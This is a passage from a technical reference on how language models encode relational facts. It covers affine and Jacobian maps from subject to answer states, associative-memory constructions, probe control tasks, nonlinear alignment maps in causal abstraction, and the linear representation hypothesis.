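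Every attribute has a vector of 1s and −1s with 6 log₂ N entries, chosen so that no two attributes are too similar. A subject's vector is a stack of R blocks, one for each relation, and each block contains the vector of the right answer. The vector for relation j contains only the number j. Attention combines the subject and relation vectors, and an MLP then processes each entry v of each block ℓ as follows:

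relu(v − p) − relu(−v − p), where p = 2|ℓ − j|

Here relu(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. In the block for the relation in question, p is 0 and the result is v. In every other block, p is at least 2, and since v is either 1 or −1, both terms are 0. The MLP then adds up the blocks, which gives the right answer.

The earlier example of "on" and "no" fits into two dimensions. Let 1 stand for the letter "o" and −1 for "n", and let the first block hold the first letter and the second block the last letter. The state for "on" is then (1, −1) and the state for "no" is (−1, 1). To find the last letter of "on", set j = 2:

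- Block 1 gives relu(1 − 2) − relu(−1 − 2) = 0.
- Block 2 gives relu(−1) − relu(1) = −1, which stands for "n".

The same network gets the other three answers right too, which no shared matrix with relation constants can do.

With j fixed at 2, the output equals the second coordinate for every state whose entries lie between −2 and 2. F is therefore exactly affine over the subjects, with W = (0, 1) and b = 0. For first letters, W is (1, 0). The averaged Jacobian would recover both matrices without a scale factor. F stops being affine further away. For the state (3, −3), block 1 gives 1 and block 2 gives −3, so the output is −2 instead of −3.

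A nonlinear gate controlled by the relation is therefore not evidence against the affine model, which only describes what happens to s once the relation is fixed. In this construction, the relations differ only in their matrices, whereas in the shared-matrix model they differ only in their constants. Ravfogel and colleagues also give a version that selects with R attention heads instead of an MLP. Each head attends to the subject only when the question is about that head's relation, and copies the matching block.

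For N subjects and R relations, the subject vectors need 6R log₂ N + 1 dimensions. With 4,096 subjects and 16 relations, that is 1,153 dimensions, and doubling the number of subjects adds only 96. The width of the MLP also grows with R log N. But the facts still have to be stored, and this construction stores each subject's answers in that subject's vector. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that the total number of parameters is about the same as in earlier constructions.

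Two-step questions, such as "Who is the mother of the wife of x?", are harder for this design. To answer them by selection alone, the subject vector would need a block for every sequence of two relations, or 256 blocks for 16 relations. Ravfogel and colleagues' alternative is to look up the intermediate person, but if the model doesn't write that person down, the lookup takes an MLP whose width grows with the number of facts. A single affine map from s is therefore less likely to work for such questions, and extra nonlinear computation should help. Consistent with this, *Patchscopes* reports that its method reached 50% accuracy on two-step questions built from the dataset of 47 relations, compared with 20% when the model answered directly and 36% when it wrote out its reasoning.

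### Facts stored in the weights

*Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024) studies networks that store facts in their attention and MLP weights. An associative memory is a matrix formed by summing one term per fact, so that multiplying it by a subject's vector returns the answer. The subject vectors are random and fixed, so they contain no information about the answers. A one-layer transformer of this kind can store a number of facts roughly proportional to its parameter count.

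For a single relation, such a memory can itself be linear in s. If the subject vectors sᵢ are orthogonal and have length 1, and aᵢ is the vector for the answer to subject i, then

W = a₁s₁ᵀ + a₂s₂ᵀ + … + a_N s_Nᵀ

returns exactly aᵢ when multiplied by sᵢ. The Jacobian at any one subject is W, which contains all N facts, so it would predict the answer for every new subject. A regression on eight subjects would learn only those eight facts. High faithfulness for a Jacobian map therefore doesn't prove that s contains the answer, because the facts may be in the weights from which the derivatives come.

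An MLP can also store facts in a way that the Jacobian mostly fails to capture. In another construction by Ravfogel and colleagues, the MLP has one neuron for every combination of subject and relation, and a neuron is active only when both match. The derivative at Apple passes only through Apple's neuron, so it contains nothing about Microsoft. An average over eight companies would contain only those companies' CEOs, which would explain the 6%. The problem would be smaller for relations with few possible answers, because eight examples could include most of those answers.

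The two accounts may describe successive stages of the same process. Rohweder and colleagues suggest that enrichment may rely on lookups of this kind, and that the relation then selects from the enriched state as in Ravfogel and colleagues' construction. If so, an affine map should work when s comes from a layer after the lookup but may fail when s comes from an earlier layer. Hernandez and colleagues took s from layer 6 for CEOs, and GPT-J may finish looking up the name after that layer.

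### What trained networks do

Ravfogel and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects to see which solution training produces. They trained the subject vectors in some networks and kept them fixed at random values in others.

| Test | Learned subject vectors | Fixed random vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest size tested that memorized all 16 relations | 128 dimensions | 512 dimensions |
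| Dimensions needed as N grows, for 8 relations | proportional to log N, plus a constant | proportional to N or its square root |
| Reading the answer from a new subject's vector with a linear map | nearly perfect | chance |
| Errors that give the same subject's answer to a different question | 84% | 39% |

The errors in the last row come from networks that were too small to memorize everything and reached accuracies of 59% and 55%. Only 0.37% of errors would be of this kind by chance. The networks with learned vectors had evidently found the right subject but couldn't separate its attributes.

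The linear readout is unusually strong evidence that s contains the answer. The facts are random, so the subjects used to fit the map don't help to predict the answer for a new subject. Each relation also gives every subject a different attribute, so the right answer for a new subject never occurs among the examples for that relation. The map can succeed only if the new subject's vector contains the answer in linear form.

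Two interventions tested whether the network uses this information. In the first, Ravfogel and colleagues made the smallest change to a subject's vector that should replace one attribute according to the linear map. The network's answer about that attribute changed accordingly, while its answers to other questions stayed largely the same. Hernandez and colleagues' causality score doesn't measure whether other relations stay the same.

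In the second intervention, they replaced all the facts with new random ones. They calculated subject vectors that should encode the new facts and kept the rest of the network frozen. The network got a substantial share of the new facts right without further training. An MLP that stored the old facts in its own weights couldn't have done this. In networks trained with fixed random vectors, accuracy was close to chance.

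The evidence from full-sized language models is weaker. Ravfogel and colleagues trained affine maps on the states of five models to predict the unembedding row for the answer's first token, and tested them on new subjects. The mean reciprocal rank was 0.69 for facts about people, 0.58 for companies and 0.44 for films. On the separate T-REx benchmark, the maps ranked the right token first 53% to 55% of the time, compared with 14% to 18% for always choosing the most common answer.

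Unlike random facts, real ones have patterns that a map can learn. For example, a Japanese name suggests that a person was born in Japan. This may be why maps applied to the subject's embedding, before any layer had processed it, already reached 0.44 for people. The increase from 0.44 to 0.69 is therefore a better measure of what the layers add than a comparison with the most common answer. The result for companies doesn't settle the question about CEOs, because it averages over six relations, including a company's industry, country and founder.

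A smaller experiment lends some support to the first-token explanation. Ravfogel and colleagues trained a one-layer language model on sentences that stated the same real facts. Linear maps from its subject embeddings predicted the first token of the answer correctly 71% of the time. In a similar experiment where each subject and answer was a single token, however many words it contained, accuracy was over 97%.

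### Control tasks

A probe that learns patterns such as the one about Japanese names may reveal more about its training data than about the language model, and a more flexible probe can learn more of these patterns. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure a related problem, a probe's ability to memorize. Its example was part-of-speech tagging, which labels words as nouns, verbs and so on. As *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) points out, a probe can do well on this task by memorizing that "walk" is usually a verb, without recognizing what the word does in its sentence.

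For the control task, researchers give each word in the vocabulary a random label, use that label wherever the word appears in the dataset, and train the same kind of probe on these labels. Since the labels are meaningless, the probe can only get them right by memorizing them. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks at similar accuracy. Low selectivity means that the probe's accuracy is poor evidence that the model contains the information, but it doesn't show that the information is missing.

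Other researchers have questioned whether control accuracy measures the probe alone. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that prompts the language model and found that it scored 74% on a control task, only 20 points below its score on the real task. By this measure it would be the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks may be too easy, since the best strategy is to memorize the words in the training set and guess the most common label for all others.

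That strategy fails on relations if the test companies are all new. A probe trained on randomly reassigned CEOs cannot predict the random CEO of a company it hasn't seen, so it will score near chance however flexible it is. Subtracting its score from that of the probe trained on the real CEOs barely changes the result, and a probe that has learned real patterns in names will still look selective. The subject's embedding is a better control for those patterns because it contains the name but not the information the layers add.

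Controls work best when they target a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether moving a hidden state from a model's written reasoning into another run will produce the right answer. States from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could predict well from position alone. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes did better than their controls. Their probability of ranking a successful state above a failed one was higher by an average of 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

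### When interventions prove too little

An intervention that uses a sufficiently flexible function does not avoid the problem, even though the language model itself has to produce the new answer. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove this in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* for causal abstraction, a framework for testing whether a network implements a given algorithm.

An algorithm for naming capitals might first identify the country and then look up its capital. To test whether a model works this way, researchers transform its hidden state with an invertible function, called an alignment map, so that one part of the result should represent the country. They replace that part with the corresponding part from a run about Germany, undo the transformation and continue the run. The intervention succeeds if the model outputs "Berlin", as the algorithm would.

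Most studies require the alignment map to be linear. Sutter and colleagues prove that without this restriction, and under fairly mild assumptions, one can align any network with any algorithm. Intuitively, if different inputs produce different hidden states, a flexible enough function can map each state to whatever value the algorithm requires. The alignment map then performs the computation that researchers attribute to the network.

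They also showed this in practice, on the task of completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is Mary. With nonlinear alignment maps, the interventions succeeded 100% of the time on language models with random weights, which can't do the task. As training progressed, simpler maps were enough for a perfect score.

Requiring linear maps generally prevents this, but it is a weaker safeguard when the subjects are only 24 countries. The results therefore still need to hold for countries that weren't used to choose the map.

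### Testing the CEO result again

A fairer test of the CEO result would train an affine map and a small neural network on the same states and compare them on new companies. Both should output a vector and compare it with the unembedding rows, because a classifier with a fixed list of names can't produce a name outside that list. The test companies should have CEOs whose first names don't occur in the training set, so that a decoder that has only learned which names are common among CEOs would fail.

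Limiting the decoder's size would make it harder for the decoder to memorize facts, but there is no obvious right size. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to trade a map's complexity against its accuracy. Researchers could instead report accuracy for a range of decoder sizes and repeat the test on an untrained language model. If a small decoder worked on the trained model and even a large decoder failed on the untrained model, the decoder alone would be unlikely to account for the accuracy on the trained model.

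If the neural network did better than the affine map, an intervention could test whether the language model uses the information that the network decodes. One could slightly change a new company's state so that the neural network predicts a different CEO, then check whether the language model's answer also changes while its answer about the headquarters stays the same. To avoid the problem that Sutter and colleagues describe, the neural network should be trained only to predict answers, not to make such edits succeed.

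If both decoders named the new CEOs correctly, the original failure would have been an estimation error. If only the neural network did, s would contain the names in a nonlinear form. If neither did, later layers would most likely be looking up the names using information in their own weights. Hernandez and colleagues' result is compatible with all three explanations.

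## Relational linearity and the claim that features are directions

Researchers often cite the success of affine maps as evidence for the linear representation hypothesis, the broader idea that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. For example, *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) counts relations such as country and capital among the evidence for the hypothesis, and lists companies and their CEOs as a case where researchers found no linear representation. But a direction represents one property, such as being in French, while an affine map takes many subjects to their objects, such as every country to its capital. The success or failure of one claim therefore doesn't automatically carry over to the other.

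Lee and colleagues separate a strong version of the hypothesis, in which all features are directions, from a weak one, in which some are. A single counterexample would refute the strong version, but the weak one is almost impossible to refute because each failure concerns only one feature in one model. They argue that such a claim is well defined only once it specifies the model, the place in the network, the feature and the test data. The same applies to claims about the affine model, because its success varies with the layer and the relation.

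### Three meanings of "direction"

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, consider features with two values, such as male and female. They define such a feature by pairs of words that differ in nothing else, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman". The claim that the feature is a direction can then mean three things:

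- Subspace: the differences between the vectors in each pair all point the same way.
- Measurement: a linear probe can read the feature from the model's state.
- Intervention: adding a fixed vector to the state changes the feature and leaves other features alone.

At the final layer, the subspace version implies the measurement version. The log-odds of "queen" over "king" are the difference between their scores:

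log [P(queen) / P(king)] = (u_queen − u_king)·o

If all the pair differences are positive multiples of one vector g, this equals α(g·o), where the positive number α depends on the pair but g does not. So g measures gender whichever pair the model is choosing between.

This is a strong requirement if taken literally. In a sentence about chess that ends "the game is over when a player can't save the", a model should strongly prefer "king" to "queen". If the differences were exactly parallel, it would also have to prefer "man" to "woman" there. Park and colleagues expect the differences to be only roughly parallel. They tested 27 features in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, and for all but one, the step from a thing to one of its parts, the pair differences lined up with their average much better than differences between random words did. The directions also worked as probes. The one they computed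 from French and Spanish word pairs separated passages from the French and Spanish Wikipedias, although they hadn't used any passages to find it.

Changing a feature requires a second vector, h, because the best direction for measuring the feature needn't be the best one for changing it. Adding h to o must raise g·o without changing the corresponding product for any feature that can vary independently, such as capitalization. When Park and colleagues added their gender vector to the state for "Long live the", "queen" became the most likely next word. In a similar test, adding the vector did not change the choice between "king" and "King".

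Ordinary angles between g and h have no fixed meaning, because multiplying every output state by an invertible matrix, and undoing this in the unembedding, changes none of the model's probabilities. Park and colleagues choose an inner product that puts independent features at right angles, and prove that g and h are then the same. Park et al., in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extend the approach to features without a natural opposite, such as being about an animal. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that the right angles in both papers appear almost everywhere, including where they shouldn't. That would make them weaker evidence about meaning, but it doesn't affect the affine model, which involves no claims about angles.

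One of the 27 features, "country to capital", compares the unembedding rows for "France" and "Paris", so it involves neither s nor F, although it sounds like the relation discussed throughout this reference. It also requires only that the differences between paired rows be parallel. If they have different lengths, adding one fixed vector to the row for each country will overshoot some capitals and fall short of others. This is closer to the old findings about word vectors than to a translation from s to o, and Park and colleagues note that they don't address the activations of intermediate layers.

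### From a matrix to directions and back

The affine model does lead to directions in a middle layer. If o = Ws + b, the score of a token with unembedding row u is

u·o = u·(Ws + b) = (Wᵀu)·s + u·b

The score is therefore a constant plus the dot product of s and Wᵀu, the token's readout direction. "Paris" and "Berlin" have different readout directions for the capital relation. To decide between them, we measure s along Wᵀ(u_Paris − u_Berlin) and compare it with a threshold. So if a relation is affine, the measurement version of the feature claim holds for every choice between two of its objects.

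We can also go the other way. Suppose that somebody has trained a separate linear probe for each of k capitals, with direction rᵢ and constant tᵢ for capital i. Put the unembedding rows of the capitals into a matrix U as its columns, the directions into a matrix R in the same way, and the constants into a vector t. If the unembedding rows are linearly independent, then

W = U(UᵀU)⁻¹Rᵀ and b = U(UᵀU)⁻¹t

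give an affine map with exactly these readout directions and constants, since WᵀU = R and Uᵀb = t. The probes could be for 24 unrelated properties and the construction would still work. GPT-J's 4,096 dimensions leave room for up to 4,096 independent tokens, which is more than enough for the 24 capitals or even the 962 different mothers in the dataset.

For a fixed list of objects, then, "some affine map gives the right answers" says no more than "each object has a suitable direction". The relational claim adds something only when W also gives the right direction for an object that played no part in estimating it. The W built from probes has no particular reason to do so. For a new token with row u, it predicts

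Wᵀu = R(UᵀU)⁻¹Uᵀu

The predicted direction is a weighted sum of the old directions, with weights that depend only on how u relates to the old rows. If u is orthogonal to all of those rows, the predicted direction is zero.

The Jacobian map has passed a test of this kind. Each of the 24 countries in the dataset has a different capital, so when a country is left out of the estimate, its capital is too. The map still matches GPT-J's answer for 88% of the omitted countries. The 98% result for occupations and gender doesn't test this, because there are only two possible answers and the eight examples used for the estimate will usually include both.

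For a one-to-one relation, the relational claim is also easier to test than the feature claim. Only one country has Paris as its capital, so we can't fit a direction for that property on some countries and check it on others. We can only check whether a rule that works for other capitals also produces the direction for Paris, and W is such a rule. The same is true of CEOs, so the state for Apple could have a direction that leads to its CEO even though the estimated W doesn't produce it.

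### Directions from an inverted map

Chanin, Hunter and Camburu (2023), in *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, used affine maps to find directions for particular objects, such as "located in France". They didn't use Wᵀu. Instead they inverted the map, much as Hernandez and colleagues did to edit s:

v = W†(o − b)

Here W† is the low-rank inverse of W. They average v over the training prompts whose answer is France and rescale the average to length 1. They also take o from a layer before the last (layer 21 in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, with s from layer 17) and average it over all the object's tokens, which avoids the problem of objects that share a first token.

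A two-dimensional example shows the difference between Wᵀu and W†(o − b). Suppose W multiplies the first coordinate by 4 and leaves the second unchanged, and the token we want has u = (1, 1). Its score is 4x + y plus a constant, so its readout direction is (4, 1). But adding (4, 1) to s changes o by (16, 1), which raises the token's score by 17 and that of a rival with row (1.5, 0) by 24, so the edit favors the rival. To change o by (1, 1), we have to add the inverse of W times (1, 1), which is (0.25, 1). The token's score then rises by 2 and the rival's by 1.5. Like g and h, the two directions differ because one is used to measure and the other to edit, and in this example they are 62 degrees apart.

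Chanin and colleagues used the inverted direction both to classify subjects and to edit them. To classify a subject, they chose the object whose direction had the largest dot product with s. To edit a subject, they subtracted the old object's direction and added the new one's at every layer. They counted an edit as a success if the new object became more probable than the old one, a looser criterion than that of Hernandez and colleagues, who required the new object to be the top prediction. For comparison, they trained a linear support vector machine (SVM) on the same subject states, and also tried the average state of each object's subjects as that object's direction.

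| Method | Llama 2, accuracy | Llama 2, edits | GPT-J, accuracy | GPT-J, edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted map | 81% | 78% | 81% | 84% |
| SVM | 73% | 69% | 75% | 76% |
| Average subject state | 70% | 55% | 73% | 56% |

The SVM relies only on the claim that features are directions, since it finds a direction for each object without assuming that one matrix connects them. The inverted map does better, which suggests that W adds useful information about the directions. The evidence for this advantage is stronger for edits than for accuracy. In GPT-J, when accuracy is averaged over test facts instead of relations, the difference isn't statistically significant and the SVM scores higher in two of the five random splits.

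A smaller experiment bears more directly on objects that weren't used to estimate W. Chanin and colleagues estimated the map in Llama 2 from a single example. Accuracy was 69% when the example's object differed from the one whose direction they wanted, and 31% when it was the same. So a map estimated from a city in China can help find the direction for France, and does so better than one estimated from a French city.

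Chanin and colleagues call this unintuitive and suspect that a different object has a regularizing effect. A short calculation suggests a simpler explanation. With one example, whose states are s₀ and o₀, the constant is b = o₀ − Ws₀. If the same example also supplies o, then

W†(o₀ − b) = W†Ws₀

and o₀ has dropped out. The "direction for France" is then just the state of one French city with some of its components removed, including everything particular to that city that W preserves. If the map comes from a Chinese city with states s₁ and o₁, the result is

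W†(o₀ − o₁) + W†Ws₁

and the difference between the outputs for France and China remains. On this reading, the low score comes from the way the formula uses a single example, not from anything special about French cities.

The 69% isn't a complete test of new objects, because the method still needs one prompt with the answer "France" to obtain o. Chanin and colleagues also had to leave out one-to-one relations such as capitals, because they needed at least two subjects per object, one for training and one for testing. Their results therefore complement the 88% for capitals, where W works with only a new object's unembedding row instead of its output state.

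### Directions without an affine relation

A network can store features as directions even when a relation that depends on them isn't affine. In the chessboard example, file and rank were each a coordinate of the state, but no affine map could compute the color of a square.

Something similar seems to happen in a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes could tell whether a stone belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent 99% of the time. Lee and colleagues report that linear probes could tell black stones from white ones only 62% to 75% of the time, which on its own might suggest a nonlinear representation. But a stone's color depends on whose stone it is and whose turn it is, just as a square's color depends on file and rank. If the network also has a direction for whose turn it is, then color depends on two features that are directions without being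 a direction itself.

This is compatible with the link between W and readout directions, because the file and rank have directions but the answers "light" and "dark" don't. Finding directions for some facts about a subject therefore doesn't show whether the answer to a particular question has one.

### A linear relation on a circle

The days of the week show how a relation can be linear without each item having a direction of its own. Place the seven days on a circle, with Monday at 0 degrees and each following day 360/7, or about 51.4, degrees further round. To get from any day to the next, we multiply by the rotation matrix

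W = [cos θ, −sin θ; sin θ, cos θ], with θ = 360/7 degrees

and no constant is necessary. Let the unembedding rows for the days lie at the same angles. The day with the highest score is then always the one nearest to the output, and the affine model is exactly right for all seven days.

A translation can't do this if inputs and outputs use the same coordinates, for the same reason it couldn't do addition on Paccanaro and Hinton's circle of digits. If the coordinates differ, a matrix could convert between them, but the earlier chain of weekdays shows that the same matrix couldn't serve both "next day" and "previous day" with only the constant changing.

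The affine model still gives each answer a readout direction. The direction for "Tuesday" is the vector for Monday, because rotating Tuesday's row back by one step gives Monday's position. But the seven directions share a plane, so the model can't turn them up or down independently as separate features. For example, the vectors for Monday and Wednesday add up to a vector that points in Tuesday's direction. If every day had an independent direction, the same sum would represent Monday and Wednesday together, without involving Tuesday.

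Lee and colleagues list findings of circular representations for days and months in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. These count against the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, but if anything they make the affine model more plausible for questions about the next day. However, a circle alone doesn't show that a language model gets to the next day by rotating the representation, since it could equally well look up each answer separately.

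### Relational linearity as a property of behavior

Written out in full, the definition of relational linearity by Marconato and colleagues compares two final-layer states: f(s), after a text s, and f(s, q), after the same text and a question q. The question is linear on a subspace Γ if there are a matrix A and a vector a such that, for every text s,

P f(s, q) = P(A f(s) + a)

where P projects onto Γ. As in the earlier example, Γ would come from the names of languages if the question is which language the text is in.

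Two versions of the feature claim follow from this definition under stated conditions. The simpler one is linear probing. If Γ contains the differences between all the candidate answers, then a probe that gives answer y the score

(Aᵀu_y)·f(s) + u_y·a

and applies a softmax reproduces exactly the probabilities that the model gives those answers after the question. These weights are the readout directions from before, with A in place of W. (This is the consequence that Valer and colleagues tested at several layers.)

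The other consequence concerns the subspace formed by the readout directions Aᵀu, for all u in Γ. If this subspace lies within the span of the unembedding differences and contains the difference between the rows for "Rome" and "Roma", then the model's preference between those two words immediately after a text is a linear measure of how it would answer the question about language. Marconato and colleagues also give conditions under which one can add a vector that changes the answer to one question without affecting the answers to others.

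Two language models can assign the same probabilities to every next token after every text and still have different internal vectors. Marconato and colleagues' main theorem is that, under certain conditions, if a question is linear in one of these models, it is also linear in the other.

When both models have the same number of dimensions and meet the diversity condition introduced earlier, the proof is short. An invertible matrix M then connects their states, so that f = M f̃, where f̃ belongs to the second model. If f(s, q) = A f(s) + a, substituting gives

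f̃(s, q) = M⁻¹AM f̃(s) + M⁻¹a

The question is therefore linear in the second model too, with the matrix M⁻¹AM. Intuitively, this is because f(s) is a linear function of the log-odds between next tokens under the diversity condition. A question is then linear exactly when the log-odds after it are an affine function of the log-odds before it. Whether this holds depends only on the probabilities, so it can't differ between models whose probabilities are the same.

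Without the diversity condition, some parts of the states may not affect any probability. Models can then differ arbitrarily in those parts and even have different numbers of dimensions. The theorem still holds if the answer differences and the readout directions lie within the parts that affect probabilities.

### Why parallel differences are more fragile

A translation requires differences between whole vectors to match, and those differences can change even when the model's behavior doesn't. Marconato and colleagues give an example with three tokens, whose unembedding rows are (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1). The first coordinate of the state adds the same amount to all three scores, so it doesn't affect the probabilities. Another model could distort that coordinate in any way and behave identically.

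To see what this does to a parallelogram, take four texts with these states in the two models:

| Text | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (3, 1) |
| 3 | (5, 0) | (5, 0) |
| 4 | (5, 1) | (4, 1) |

In the first model, the step from text 1 to text 2 and the step from text 3 to text 4 are both (0, 1). In the second model they are (3, 1) and (−1, 1), which aren't parallel. These two steps agree only in the second coordinate, which is the only one that affects the probabilities. Marconato and colleagues prove the corresponding result for differences between unembedding rows, which stay parallel only within the subspace that contributes to the scores.

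The contrast between parallel differences and relational linearity is partly a matter of definition, because the definition of relational linearity already includes a projection onto a suitable subspace. If one applies a similar projection before checking for parallel differences, all equivalent models share those too. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues more generally that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same.

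For the maps from s to o in earlier sections, a further difference remains even when every dimension affects the output. Suppose that we change coordinates in the middle layer by an invertible matrix K, so that s = Ks̃, and in the final layer by M, so that o = Mõ. The affine map becomes

õ = M⁻¹WK s̃ + M⁻¹b

This is still affine. But a translation, where W is the identity, becomes a map with the matrix M⁻¹K, which is a translation only if K and M agree on the differences between subjects. An arbitrary choice of coordinates at each layer can therefore affect whether a relation is a translation, but not whether it is affine.

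### How far trained models meet the assumptions

The theorem applies only to models that behave identically, and no two separately trained models do. Marconato and colleagues point out that two models would have the same probabilities if both had enough capacity to match the distribution of their training text exactly and training found the optimum. But a fixed number of dimensions limits what a model can express, and a softmax gives every possible text some probability, even though many sequences of words never occur. The theorem also requires both models to have the same vocabulary, so it doesn't apply to a comparison of GPT-J with LLaMA, whose tokenizers differ.

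Models like GPT-J probably meet the diversity condition formally, but that may not help much in practice. Two models could differ greatly along a dimension that barely changes the probabilities and still be hard to tell apart by their behavior.

Trained models nevertheless seem more regular than the theorem requires. Researchers often plot the main directions of variation in a model's vectors and find parallel differences. Marconato and colleagues observe that large distortions in unused dimensions would dominate such plots and hide the pattern. The distortions must therefore be small, perhaps because the models meet the diversity condition or because the architecture or training method tends to produce simple arrangements.

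Their definition also covers every possible text, including nonsense, while experiments cover a few thousand sentences or a few dozen countries. A relation could be affine over real countries but still not meet the definition because of strings nobody would write.

The biggest gap is that the theorem only concerns the final layer, whereas s comes from a middle one. Two models with identical outputs can do the same computation at different depths. One might compute the color of a chess square by layer 5 and another only at layer 20. At layer 10, the map from the state to the answer could then be affine in the first model but not in the second. So the theorem does not imply Hernandez and colleagues' finding that the relations with high faithfulness in GPT-J also tended to score well in LLaMA-13B.
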